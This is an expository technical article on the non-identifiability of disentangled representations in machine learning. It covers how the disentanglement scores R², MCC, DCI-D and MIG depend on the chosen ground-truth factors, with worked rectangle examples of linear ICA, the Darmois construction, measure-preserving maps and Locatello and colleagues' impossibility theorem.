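# Non-identifiability of disentangled representations and its consequences for measuring disentanglement

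## Factors, codes and the scores that compare them

A disentangled representation is an encoding of data in which each number tracks one underlying feature of the data and no other. Machine learning researchers have studied such encodings mostly on images. In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) give the example of face photographs, where a disentangled encoding might have one number each for face size, hairstyle, eye colour and expression. People could read such an encoding, and a later system could pick out the parts it needs. But to check whether a network has learned one, somebody must first say which features count as the underlying ones. This is hard, and in some cases there may be no single right answer.

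### Two steps forward, one step back

Most work on the subject starts from a story about where data come from, which Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, tell in two steps. Some process first draws values for a few quantities $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, the *factors of variation* (factors, for short). Take the horizontal position and the brightness of a disc. A function $g$, the *mixing function*, then turns these values into an observation $x = g(z)$, say a picture of the disc made of a few thousand pixels. (Locatello and colleagues let chance enter at this step too, but the version without noise is enough here.)

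The learner is given only the pictures, not $z$ or $g$. It trains an *encoder* $f$, a network that maps each picture $x$ to a short list of numbers $c = f(x)$. Each number in the list is a *code*.

Intuitively, a change in one factor should change one code. If the disc slides to the right, for example, one code should change while the rest stay the same. A representation is disentangled if each code depends on at most one factor, and entangled if at least one code depends on several. Both terms are relative to a *factorisation*, which is a choice of which quantities count as the separate factors of a data set. Codes that are disentangled with respect to one factorisation can be entangled with respect to another.

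The standard tool in this literature is the variational autoencoder (VAE). One network compresses each picture into a few noisy codes, and a second network, the decoder, rebuilds the picture from them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and codes that closely follow the prior, a simple distribution fixed in advance, which is typically a set of independent bell curves. Many disentanglement methods are VAEs that put more weight on matching the prior.

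Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, point out that even perfect training only matches a VAE's distribution of pictures to the real one and leaves the rest of the model unconstrained. Their example is a prior made of identical, independent bell curves, which together form a round cloud that looks the same after a rotation. One can therefore rotate the codes and build the reverse rotation into the decoder. The result is a second model that generates exactly the same pictures from different codes, so the pictures give no reason to prefer either model. Locatello and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem that extends the problem well beyond this kind of prior.

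### Identifiable, but up to what?

Khemakhem and colleagues write the ideal situation as an implication. Let $\theta$ and $\theta'$ be two settings of a model's parameters, and let $p_\theta(x)$ be the distribution of observations that the model generates under $\theta$. The model is *identifiable* if

$$p_\theta(x) = p_{\theta'}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \theta = \theta'.$$

Strict identifiability would require two models that fit the data equally well to be the same model, including their hidden factors. This is too strict in practice, since it doesn't matter whether the brightness code comes before the position code, or whether position is measured in centimetres or pixels. Theorists therefore settle for identifiability *up to a class of transformations*, which means that the factors of any two models that fit the data perfectly differ only by a transformation in that class.

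*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives a matching definition for a single trained encoder. Applying the mixing function $g$ and then the encoder $f$ gives a map from factors to codes, $h = f \circ g$. The encoder identifies the factors up to a class $\mathcal{G}$ if $h$ belongs to $\mathcal{G}$. The paper lists three standard classes, which are easy to see with the disc's position $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$.

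- **Permutation and rescaling.** The codes are the factors in some order, each multiplied by a non-zero constant. Example: $(c_1, c_2) = (-3z_2,\; 0.5z_1)$.
- **A separate nonlinear change of each coordinate.** Each code is a smooth invertible function of exactly one factor, again in any order. Example: $(c_1, c_2) = (z_1^3,\; \tanh z_2)$.
- **Any invertible affine map.** The codes are $Az + b$, where the matrix $A$ has an inverse. Example: $(c_1, c_2) = (z_1 + z_2,\; z_1 - z_2)$.

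In the affine example, both codes depend on both factors, so the representation is thoroughly entangled. It loses no information, since half the sum of the two codes is $z_1$. Under a theorem that guarantees identification up to affine maps, this representation still counts as a success. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves recovery up to an affine map under one set of assumptions, and recovery up to permutations and sign flips only under a narrower set. A claim that a method identifies the factors is therefore incomplete unless it also names the class of maps up to which they are identified.

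### A hidden answer, or no single answer

If two factorisations generate exactly the same data, two different claims could follow, and they are easy to confuse. A factorisation is *canonical* here if there is a stronger case for it being the correct one than for any rival.

One claim is that a canonical factorisation exists but the data do not show which it is. Suppose two people talk at once in a room with two microphones, each of which picks up a blend of their voices. The recordings alone may fit many ways of splitting the sound in two, but there were two actual voices, so one of those splits is right. Locatello and colleagues describe non-identifiability in similar terms when they write that, after seeing the data, one can construct infinitely many models that generate them, any of which could be the *true* causal model. This description assumes that a true model exists.

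The other claim is that several factorisations are equally correct, so no further measurement could show which one is right. Joshi and colleagues give an example in passing. An electrical circuit has a temperature, resistance, current and voltage, and physical laws relate the four. One can list all four as factors or only temperature and current. They call the shorter list "equally valid" and say that the choice depends on what the representation is for.

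If the right factors exist but are hidden, more information can reveal them, such as labels, a second recording, or an experiment that changes one factor at a time. Such information does not help when no set of factors is privileged, and someone then has to choose a set to suit a purpose. A rough way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether a complete record of how the data were generated would still leave the right factors undecided.

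Mathematics alone does not settle the choice between them. A proof that two factorisations generate the same data shows that the data cannot distinguish them, but leaves open whether something else could. The formal definitions are not neutral either. The condition on $h = f \circ g$ refers to *the* factors and *the* mixing function, so anyone who uses it assumes, at least for the length of the proof, that a single correct list exists.

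Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, come close to distinguishing a canonical factorisation that is unknown from one that doesn't exist. They define a representation as disentangled only with respect to a stated way of splitting up the changes that a world allows, and they accept that several splits may be possible. They also assume that the structure of the world dictates one *natural* split, which a learner has to find. The definition works without this assumption, so someone can accept the definition and still hold that there is no canonical factorisation. The cases that follow are sorted by this distinction.

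### Four scores

Researchers need to measure disentanglement numerically, whatever they believe about canonical factorisations. They usually run the encoder on data whose factor values are known, and compare the codes with these *ground-truth factors*. Four scores are common, and each has certain transformations for which codes that differ from the factors only by such a transformation still get full marks.

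**R²** measures how well a linear formula can predict the factors from the codes. The procedure in *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) fits a matrix $A$ and an offset $b$ by least squares and compares the remaining error with the total spread of the factors:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert z_i - (A c_i + b) \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert z_i - \bar{z} \rVert^2}.$$

Here $i$ indexes the samples and $\bar z$ is the mean of the factors. An R² of 1 means perfect linear recovery. The regression can undo any invertible affine map, so applying one to the code does not change R². As Joshi and colleagues note, R² is therefore the same for a disentangled code and an invertible linear mixture of it. A nonlinear change of the coordinates, however, lowers R².

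**MCC**, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each factor with one code. One computes the correlation between every factor and every code, drops the signs, and looks for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. The score is the average correlation over that pairing. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023), which credits the measure to Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), has it in one line:

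$$\mathrm{MCC} = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{d} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \bigl| \mathrm{corr}(z_j, c_{\pi(j)}) \bigr|,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of matching $d$ codes to $d$ factors. The search over pairings matters. If an encoder recovers two independent factors perfectly but in swapped order, a comparison place by place gives an average correlation of zero, and *ICE-BeeM* (2020) uses a two-variable example of this kind to motivate the matching step.

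MCC with Pearson correlation is unaffected by permuting or rescaling the coordinates. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) instead uses Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks rather than values. A function that always rises or always falls preserves or reverses the ranks, so this version is also unaffected by applying a separate function of this kind to each coordinate, even a nonlinear one. Both versions can change when coordinates are mixed.

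**DCI-D** is the disentanglement part of a trio (disentanglement, completeness, informativeness) that Eastwood and Williams introduced. It takes more steps than the others.

1. Train a predictor for each of the $K$ factors, with all the codes as input.
2. Read off how much each predictor relies on each code. This gives a table of importances $R_{ij}$, for code $i$ and factor $j$. With a linear predictor the importance is the absolute size of the weight. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it is the share of branching points that use the code.
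3. For each code, turn its importances into shares, $P_{ij} = R_{ij} / \sum_k R_{ik}$, and measure how concentrated they are:

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}.$$

4. Average the $D_i$, weighting each code by its part in the total importance, so that idle codes hardly count.

A code gets $D_i = 1$ if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor to measure whether a single code captures it. Informativeness measures how well the codes predict the factors.

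DCI-D is unaffected by permuting or rescaling the codes and, with a flexible enough predictor, by a nonlinear change of each coordinate. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) prove a kind of converse that requires all three DCI scores. If all three equal 1, there are as many codes as factors, and the predictor is linear, then the codes (scaled to unit variance) are the factors up to order and sign. If the predictor is nonlinear, then under a condition on how importance is measured, the codes are the factors up to order and a separate invertible change of each.

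The choice of predictor affects the score. In Eastwood and Williams's original experiments on computer-generated pictures of a teapot, the same VAE scored 0.67 for disentanglement with a linear predictor and 0.86 with a random forest.

**MIG**, the mutual information gap, comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. The mutual information $I(c_j; z_k)$ is the amount by which knowledge of code $j$ reduces uncertainty about factor $k$. For each factor one finds the most informative code, subtracts the mutual information of the runner-up, and divides by the factor's entropy $H(z_k)$, which is the uncertainty before anyone looks at a code:

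$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{H(z_k)} \Bigl( I(c_{j^{(k)}}; z_k) - \max_{j \neq j^{(k)}} I(c_j; z_k) \Bigr),$$

with $j^{(k)}$ the most informative code for factor $k$. A rotation spreads the information about a factor over several codes and closes the gap, which is why Chen and colleagues subtract the runner-up at all. An invertible change of a single code leaves mutual information as it was. So in principle MIG tolerates permutation, rescaling and separate nonlinear changes. In practice, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, explain, most public implementations sort factors and codes into bins and count, and the result shifts with the size of the bins.

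MIG also measures something slightly different from DCI-D: it is high when each factor is held in a single code, even if that code also holds other factors. Carbonneau and colleagues tested an encoding of four angles in which each angle takes up two codes, its cosine and its sine. Each code depends on only one angle. DCI-D with a random forest was 1.0, and MIG was 0.0.

A small calculation puts the four side by side. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent, each equally likely to be $-2$, $-1$, $1$ or $2$, and assume unlimited data, a linear predictor for DCI-D and no binning for MIG. The definitions then give these values:

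| Codes | R² | MCC (Pearson) | DCI-D | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(-3z_2,\; 0.5z_1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(z_1^3,\; z_2^3)$ | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |
| $(z_1+z_2,\; z_1-z_2)$ | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row runs from full marks to nothing for one and the same encoder. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues use an evenly mixed code of this sort to make the point that perfect linear recovery can go with the worst possible disentanglement score. There is no contradiction in it, because R² accepts affine maps and the others do not. But a paper that reports only one of these numbers has also chosen, perhaps without saying so, which class of transformations to forgive. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and on nonlinear independent component analysis, the older field that tries to recover independent signals from their mixtures. MCC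 was the main score in 25 of them, R² in 9 and DCI in 2, and none used MIG. (They also find conditions under which each of the popular scores misleads.)

### The list that goes in

All four scores require a list of ground-truth factors and their values for each sample. The factors appear in the formulas for R², MCC and MIG, and the predictors in DCI-D learn to predict them. *ICE-BeeM* is the one partial exception, because it also treats a consistently high MCC as a sign that a different random start barely changes the learned codes. That shows whether training is repeatable, but training can be perfectly repeatable even when every code is entangled.

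Chen and colleagues write that a score of this type is possible when both the true factors are known and there is reason to believe that this set of factors is itself disentangled. Carbonneau and colleagues observe that all the metrics they survey assume that a set of independent factors exists, and they leave the selection of factors to the application. Eastwood and Williams identified part of the problem in 2018, warning that if the data determine the factors only up to a rotation, informativeness remains valid but disentanglement and completeness do not, since both depend on an arbitrary choice of rotation.

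The scores in the bottom row of the table depend on the list of ground-truth factors. Changing that list to $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$, with the same encoder and data, raises DCI-D for that row from 0 to 1 and MCC from 0.71 to 1. An encoder that outputs $z_1$ and $z_2$ then scores 0 on DCI-D and 0.71 on MCC. If a canonical factorisation exists but is unknown, one of the two lists is wrong, and so are the scores computed from it. If none exists, both sets of scores are correct, each relative to its own list.

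The listed factors for the teapot pictures are the five quantities Eastwood and Williams used to generate them: two angles for the pose, and the amounts of red, green and blue in the colour. A network that described the same teapots by hue, saturation and brightness would get a lower disentanglement score, because each of those three quantities depends on several of the listed factors.

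## Rectangles measured two ways, and the impossibility theorems

Two numbers fix the size and shape of a rectangle, but there is more than one sensible pair to choose. A glazier who cuts a pane works with its width and height. Somebody who buys a poster may think first about its area and then about its aspect ratio, the height divided by the width. Each pair determines the other, so neither description leaves anything out. (The rectangle example is the author's own illustration, and its numbers follow from the definitions.)

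On a logarithmic scale the two descriptions differ only by a rotation. Write $z_1$ for log width and $z_2$ for log height. Area is width times height, so log area is $z_1 + z_2$, and the log aspect ratio is $z_2 - z_1$. Dividing both by $\sqrt 2$ gives

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2},$$

which are the coordinates of the same point after a 45° turn of the axes.

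Suppose a program picks $z_1$ and $z_2$ independently from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and draws the corresponding rectangle. As with the VAE prior in the first section, the round cloud of points looks the same from the turned axes, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent standard Gaussians. A second program could pick $u_1$ and $u_2$ independently from the same bell curve and draw the matching rectangle, and we couldn't tell which program made the pictures, however many we had.

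Suppose an encoder outputs $u_1$ and $u_2$, but the ground-truth factors are listed as $z_1$ and $z_2$. Apart from scale and sign, this is the evenly mixed code from the first section's table, so it also scores 1 for R², 0.71 for MCC, and 0 for both MIG and DCI-D with linear importances. The scores are the same if the encoder outputs $z_1$ and $z_2$ and the listed factors are $u_1$ and $u_2$. Although the two programs' pictures are indistinguishable, a network that encodes area and aspect ratio gets 0 for disentanglement with the first program's list of factors and the maximum score with the second's.

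### What independence selects

The tie between the two descriptions depends on $z_1$ and $z_2$ following bell curves. Suppose the first program instead picks them uniformly between $-1$ and 1. The points then fill a square, which becomes a diamond when plotted on the turned axes. Area and aspect ratio are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent. A rectangle with the largest possible area must have an aspect ratio of 1, because both sides are at their maximum, while a rectangle of middling area can be anything from long and flat to tall and thin. Width and height are still independent, so a learner that looks for independent codes has a reason to choose them.

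Linear independent component analysis (ICA) turns this into a theorem. It assumes observations $x = Az$, where the sources $z$ are independent and $A$ is an unknown invertible matrix. For example, two instruments might each report a fixed blend of log width and log height. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defined the task as finding the linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible. *Uniqueness of real and complex linear independent component analysis revisited* (Theis, 2004) states Comon's uniqueness result that, under mild assumptions, a random vector and its linear image both have independent components only if the linear map is a permutation times a rescaling. So if a linear transformation of the readings gives independent outputs, those outputs are the sources, apart from their order and scale. The assumption that matters here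 is that at most one of the sources is Gaussian, as stated in *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022).

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, derive the Gaussian exception in one line. Let $z$ be a vector of $n$ independent standard Gaussians and let $x = Uz$, where $U$ is an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation that may include a reflection. The density of $x$ is

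$$p(x) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{n/2}} \exp\!\Bigl(-\tfrac12 \lVert U^{\top} x \rVert^2\Bigr) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{n/2}} \exp\!\Bigl(-\tfrac12 \lVert x \rVert^2\Bigr),$$

because a rotation does not change the length of a vector. $U$ has dropped out, so the data contain no information about it. They also give a rougher argument by counting. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution completely, and $n$ readings have only about $n^2/2$ covariances, which is too few to solve for the $n^2$ entries of a mixing matrix. With two readings there are two variances and one covariance for four unknown entries, and the missing number is the angle of rotation.

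Non-Gaussian distributions carry further information that can determine the angle. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that, by the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to a Gaussian than the variables that go into it. One can therefore find the sources by looking for the least Gaussian codes. For the uniform rectangles, we can measure this effect with the excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian and $-1.2$ for a uniform distribution. If the axes make an angle $\theta$ with the width and height axes, each code has an excess kurtosis of $-1.2(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta)$. This is $-1.2$ at 0° and $-0.6$ at 45°, where the codes are area and aspect ratio. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are Gaussian, the excess kurtosis is 0 at every angle, so the search cannot distinguish one angle from another.

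The same rectangles can have different independent factors, or none, depending on how they were sampled, even when the distributions aren't Gaussian. Suppose the second program draws $u_1$ and $u_2$ uniformly. Then area and aspect ratio fill a square, width and height fill a diamond, and linear ICA returns area and aspect ratio rather than width and height. The pooled points from both collections fill an eight-pointed star. Two independent codes would have to fill a rectangle in the plane (or a grid of separate rectangles), and no linear change of coordinates turns the star into either, so no linear pair of codes is independent.

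The first section suggested asking whether a complete record of how the data were generated would settle which factors are right. For rectangles, this depends on what one wants the factors for. The program's source code settles which two numbers it drew, so there is a right answer for someone who wants to reconstruct the program, even though the data don't reveal it in the Gaussian case. But a glazier who read the source code would still have no reason to start thinking in areas.

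### Independent codes from any data at all

Pictures depend nonlinearly on log width and log height, and a neural network can compute nonlinear codes from them. If a learner may use any smooth invertible function, requiring independence no longer identifies the sources, even for the uniform rectangles. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) lists two general ways to build spurious solutions, which are codes whose components are perfectly independent but mix the sources. Both appear in Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), *Nonlinear independent component analysis*.

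One of them is the Darmois construction. It uses cumulative distribution functions, which convert a value into its percentile, the share of cases at or below it. The construction starts from observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with a smooth joint density.

1. Replace $x_1$ with its percentile, $y_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1)$. Whatever the distribution of $x_1$ was, $y_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace $x_2$ with its percentile among the cases that share the same $x_1$, that is, $y_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1)$. For every value of $x_1$ this is again uniform between 0 and 1. Knowing $x_1$ therefore tells one nothing about $y_2$, and the two codes are independent.
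3. Go on in the same way, with $y_i = P(X_i \le x_i \mid X_1 = x_1, \dots, X_{i-1} = x_{i-1})$.

*The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) reviews the proof and compares its procedure to Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, the linear algebra routine that makes a set of vectors perpendicular one at a time. The proof's procedure removes every kind of dependence, not just the correlation that Gram–Schmidt removes.

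For the uniform rectangles one can do the calculation by hand. Let the observations be log area, $x_1 = z_1 + z_2$, and log aspect ratio, $x_2 = z_2 - z_1$. Large areas are rare, because both sides have to be long at once, and the percentile of a positive $x_1$ works out as $y_1 = 1 - (2 - x_1)^2/8$. Among rectangles with a given area, the log aspect ratio is uniform between $-(2 - |x_1|)$ and $2 - |x_1|$. Its percentile there is

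$$y_2 = \tfrac12\Bigl(1 + \frac{x_2}{2 - |x_1|}\Bigr).$$

So $y_1$ is the percentile of the area, and $y_2$ is how far the shape lies along the range that this area permits, from flattest to tallest. The two are exactly independent and both are uniform. If one starts from the aspect ratio instead, the same steps give a different independent pair. The percentiles of width and height are a further one. Here are all of them for a rectangle 1.65 wide and 1 high ($z_1 = 0.5$, $z_2 = 0$) and for one that is wider but equally high ($z_1 = 0.8$, $z_2 = 0$):

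| Codes, all independent and uniform | 1.65 × 1 | 2.23 × 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile of width; percentile of height | 0.75; 0.50 | 0.90; 0.50 |
| Percentile of area; aspect ratio within its range | 0.72; 0.33 | 0.82; 0.17 |
| Percentile of aspect ratio; area within its range | 0.28; 0.67 | 0.18; 0.83 |

Only the width changes between the columns. One code responds in the top row, and both respond in the other two. But the codes in every row pass a check for independence.

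The construction uses only the observations, not the sources. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that the construction's outputs are independent even if the sources were not. The first code is the first observation on a new scale, however many sources that observation mixes. In the nonlinear setting, finding independent components therefore doesn't guarantee recovering the sources, whereas with linear mixing and at most one Gaussian source, the two tasks are equivalent.

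Searching for non-Gaussian codes no longer helps either, because a learner can make even a badly mixed code arbitrarily non-Gaussian. As *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* explains, one can give a code any distribution by replacing each value with its percentile, and then with the value at that percentile of the target distribution. This transforms each code separately, so independent codes stay independent.

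### Maps that leave the distribution alone

The other way to build spurious solutions is to start with independent codes and mix them. A *measure-preserving map* moves individual points but leaves the distribution unchanged, so if $z$ follows the distribution, $m(z)$ does too. The simplest example is rotating the round Gaussian cloud. Applying such a map to independent codes produces new codes with the same distribution, and if the map mixes coordinates, the new codes are mixtures of the original ones.

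The few rotations that leave a square in place only swap or flip its axes, which is why linear ICA works for the uniform rectangles. A nonlinear map can leave the square in place and do more than swap or flip its axes. Hyvärinen and Pajunen give a two-dimensional example, which *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) writes out for points spread evenly over the square $[-1, 1]^2$. Points farther than $c$ from the centre stay where they are. A point at a distance $r \le c$ rotates about the centre by the angle $a(r - c)$, which shrinks to zero at $r = c$, so the map is continuous.

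The points remain evenly spread because each thin ring rotates rigidly. With $a = 3.6$ and $c = 0.9$, the values in Ghosh and colleagues' picture, the whirlpool covers about 64% of the square. The point $(0.45, 0)$ turns by about 93° clockwise and lands near $(-0.02, -0.45)$, while the point $(0.95, 0)$ does not move. If the coordinates are log width and log height, the first new code is log width near the edge of the square and roughly log height for rectangles halfway out from the centre. Probably no one would want this code, but its points are spread as evenly as the original's.

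There are infinitely many maps of this kind, since $a$ and $c$ can vary and the maps can be composed. Hyvärinen and Pajunen conclude that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing functions are unrestricted. This assumes that the observations are not linked, for example by their order in time.

### The theorem of Locatello and colleagues

By 2019 many machine learning papers were proposing VAEs meant to find the factors of image data from the images alone. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019), the conference version of *A Sober Look*, restated the old problem in the terms of this newer literature. Its Theorem 1 is as follows, with letters changed to match the first section.

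**Theorem.** Let $z$ have $d > 1$ independent components, with density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many invertible maps $m$, from the set of possible values of $z$ to itself, such that

- $m(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, and
- $\partial m_i / \partial z_j \neq 0$ for all $i$ and $j$, at almost every point.

The second condition means that a small change in any one factor changes every coordinate of $m(z)$. Locatello and colleagues call $z$ and $m(z)$ *completely entangled* with each other.

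The proof takes the one case where free rotation is easy, the Gaussian, and carries every other distribution over to it.

1. Convert each factor to its percentile, $F_i(z_i)$, where $F_i$ is the cumulative distribution function of $z_i$. The result is uniform on a cube.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value on a standard bell curve, with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution function. The result is a round Gaussian cloud. Neither step has mixed any coordinates.
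3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix $A$ that has no zero entries. The cloud looks the same as before, but every coordinate is now a blend of all the others.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1, coordinate by coordinate. This restores the original distribution but leaves the blending in place.

If $G_i(z_i) = \Phi^{-1}(F_i(z_i))$ stands for the first two steps, the whole map and its derivatives are

$$m_i(z) = G_i^{-1}\Bigl(\sum_j A_{ij}\, G_j(z_j)\Bigr), \qquad \frac{\partial m_i}{\partial z_j} = A_{ij}\, \frac{G_j'(z_j)}{G_i'(m_i(z))}.$$

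$G_i$ and $G_j$ are increasing functions, so their slopes are positive almost everywhere. A derivative can then be zero only if $A_{ij}$ is zero, which step 3 ruled out.

The proof also needs infinitely many suitable matrices, which the paper's appendix builds from a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5. Let $v$ be the vector whose first entry is $\sqrt{\alpha}$ and whose other entries are all $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/(d-1)}$, which has length 1, and set $A = I - 2vv^{\top}$. This matrix is a reflection, so it is orthogonal, and none of its entries is zero. Each $\alpha$ gives a different matrix and so a different map.

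In two dimensions a 45° rotation does the job, and the uniform rectangles show what comes out. Describe each rectangle by the percentiles of its width and height, so that the points fill the square from 0 to 1. The wider rectangle in the table above is $(0.9, 0.5)$. Step 2 turns this into $(1.28, 0)$, since 90% of a standard bell curve lies below 1.28 and half lies below 0. Rotating by 45° gives $(0.91, 0.91)$, and converting back to percentiles gives about $(0.82, 0.82)$. Now hold the width at 0.9 and vary only the height:

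| Width, height (percentiles) | New codes |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.97, 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.3 | 0.90, 0.70 |
| 0.9, 0.5 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| 0.9, 0.7 | 0.70, 0.90 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.50, 0.97 |

Both codes change at every step, but they still have meaning. The first is high for rectangles that are wide for their height, and the second is high for rectangles that are large in both directions. These are roughly the poster buyer's shape and size, adjusted nonlinearly just enough to make the two codes exactly independent. Linear ICA ruled out this description only because it does not allow nonlinear adjustments.

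The bending also barely changes the scores. Measured against the percentiles of width and height, the new codes get an R² of 0.95 and an MCC of 0.69, compared with 1 and 0.71 for the Gaussian rectangles. MIG and DCI-D with linear importances are 0 in both cases.

Suppose pictures come from factors $z$ through a mixing function $g$. A rival model has factors $\hat z = m(z)$ and the mixing function $g \circ m^{-1}$, which undoes $m$ and then applies $g$. Both models generate the same pictures with the same probabilities, and both have independent factors with the same distribution. An encoder whose codes match $z$ one to one is completely entangled with respect to $\hat z$. An encoder given only pictures can't be disentangled with respect to both sets of factors, and the pictures provide no evidence for preferring either set.

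Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) note in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the result holds even with unlimited data, whereas simple methods that learn from labelled examples would then converge on the right answer. They call $z$ and its rival "equally plausible".

Locatello and colleagues write that their impossibility result may not surprise readers who know the literature on ICA or causality, and they cite Hyvärinen and Pajunen for similar results. They claim that their main novelty is the explicit construction of two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other. The whirlpool entangles the factors only partly, because it leaves the outer part of the square unchanged.

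### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 covers only independent factors, but assuming dependent ones probably doesn't help much. In a footnote, Locatello and colleagues say they expect a similar result to hold for dependent factors. Ghosh and colleagues cite an argument by Khemakhem and colleagues that, without further information about each observation, a model with *any* fixed distribution over its factors is unidentifiable.

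A more important limitation is that the theorem is about arbitrary generative models. The proof constructs $m$ from the distribution of $z$ alone, without using $g$. It assumes that $g \circ m^{-1}$ is as acceptable a mixing function as $g$, so it doesn't use anything a learner knows or assumes about mixing functions. If some assumption admits $g$ and excludes every such alternative, the theorem no longer applies, and several theorems restore uniqueness this way. The commentary likewise says that, in practice, real generative processes may have structure that the theorem leaves out, and a learning method may naturally settle on the true factors rather than a scrambled version.

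Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning disentangled representations from unlabelled data requires *inductive biases*, preferences for some solutions among those that fit equally well. They say these biases are needed in both the models and the data sets. A bias in the model makes the learner settle on a specific set of solutions, and the data must come from a process that those solutions match.

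The rectangles show why both are necessary. Suppose a learner prefers codes that each move as few edges of the drawing as possible. If the rectangles are centred, changing the width moves only the two vertical edges, while changing the area at a fixed aspect ratio moves all four, so this learner would find width and height. Those are the factors that the first Gaussian program sampled, but not the second, although the pictures are the same. The learner's preference is therefore an assumption about how the data were generated, and it can't be tested from the data alone.

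Preferring simple mixing functions has a similar problem, at least for the Gaussian rectangles. The program that starts from area and aspect ratio computes the width as $e^{(u_1 - u_2)/\sqrt 2}$ and the height as $e^{(u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt 2}$, while the program that starts from width and height computes them as $e^{z_1}$ and $e^{z_2}$. The second pair of formulas is a little shorter, but that seems a weak reason to call width and height the true factors. Simplicity is a stronger reason in the uniform case, because the formulas for the theorem's alternative involve bell-curve percentiles.

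The theorem also does not establish whether one of the models is the true one. Locatello and colleagues assume a true generative model that cannot be identified from the data, as the first section described, but the mathematics is symmetric. The inverse of $m$ maps $\hat z$ back to $z$, preserves the distribution, and mixes the coordinates just as thoroughly, so somebody who had started from $\hat z$ would have called $z$ the scrambled version. On an artificial benchmark, the generating program breaks the symmetry. Photographs of the world have no such program, so one would need some other reason to think that a privileged list exists.

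The theorem also does not predict what a network will learn. Every real training method has biases, whether or not anyone chose them, and experiments are needed to find out whether these biases favour the listed factors. The conference paper reports results from more than 12,000 models trained for that purpose.

### A uniqueness claim that failed the test

Measure-preserving maps can also help check claims that some condition makes the factors unique. *Desiderata for Representation Learning: A Causal Perspective*, by Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan, made one such claim in its first version, from September 2021. Its Theorem 11 used a condition called *independent support*, which means that every combination of individually possible code values can occur. For the uniform rectangles, width and height meet the condition because they fill a square. Area and aspect ratio don't, since the largest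 area never occurs with an elongated shape.

Independent support depends on which combinations of values occur, not how often, so it is a weaker condition than independence. It would still hold if wide rectangles tended to be tall, as long as every combination of width and height sometimes occurred. This made the claim attractive, because factors in real data are often correlated. According to the theorem, among all representations that carry the same information and take values in a bounded region, one with independent support is unique up to the order of the codes and a separate invertible change of each. The result required no labels and no assumption about the mixing function.

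Ghosh and colleagues tested the theorem with the whirlpool. They took factors spread evenly over a square, mixed them with an invertible matrix to get the observations, and compared two representations, the original factors and the factors turned by the whirlpool. Both are continuous functions of the observations. They carry the same information, since replacing $a$ with $-a$ reverses the whirlpool. Both fill the same bounded square, so both have independent support. All the premises hold, yet the second representation is not a reordering of the first with separate changes to each code, so the theorem was false as stated.

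The whirlpool works as a counterexample because it is continuous and moves only points inside the square. The boundary stays the same, so a condition on the outline of the distribution can't rule the map out. A 45° rotation would not have worked, because it turns the square into a diamond and the condition excludes it. The map from Theorem 1 would not have worked directly either, because for the uniform square it is discontinuous at some of the corners, and the claim was only about continuous representations.

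Ghosh and colleagues stress that the construction comes from the 1999 paper. They also warn that a condition can survive such a test without guaranteeing identifiability, because a proof has to exclude every possible rival, not just the known families. They apply this warning to their own 2021 work on independent mechanism analysis. It rules out some of the usual counterexamples by restricting the mixing function, but they don't regard it as a full identifiability result.

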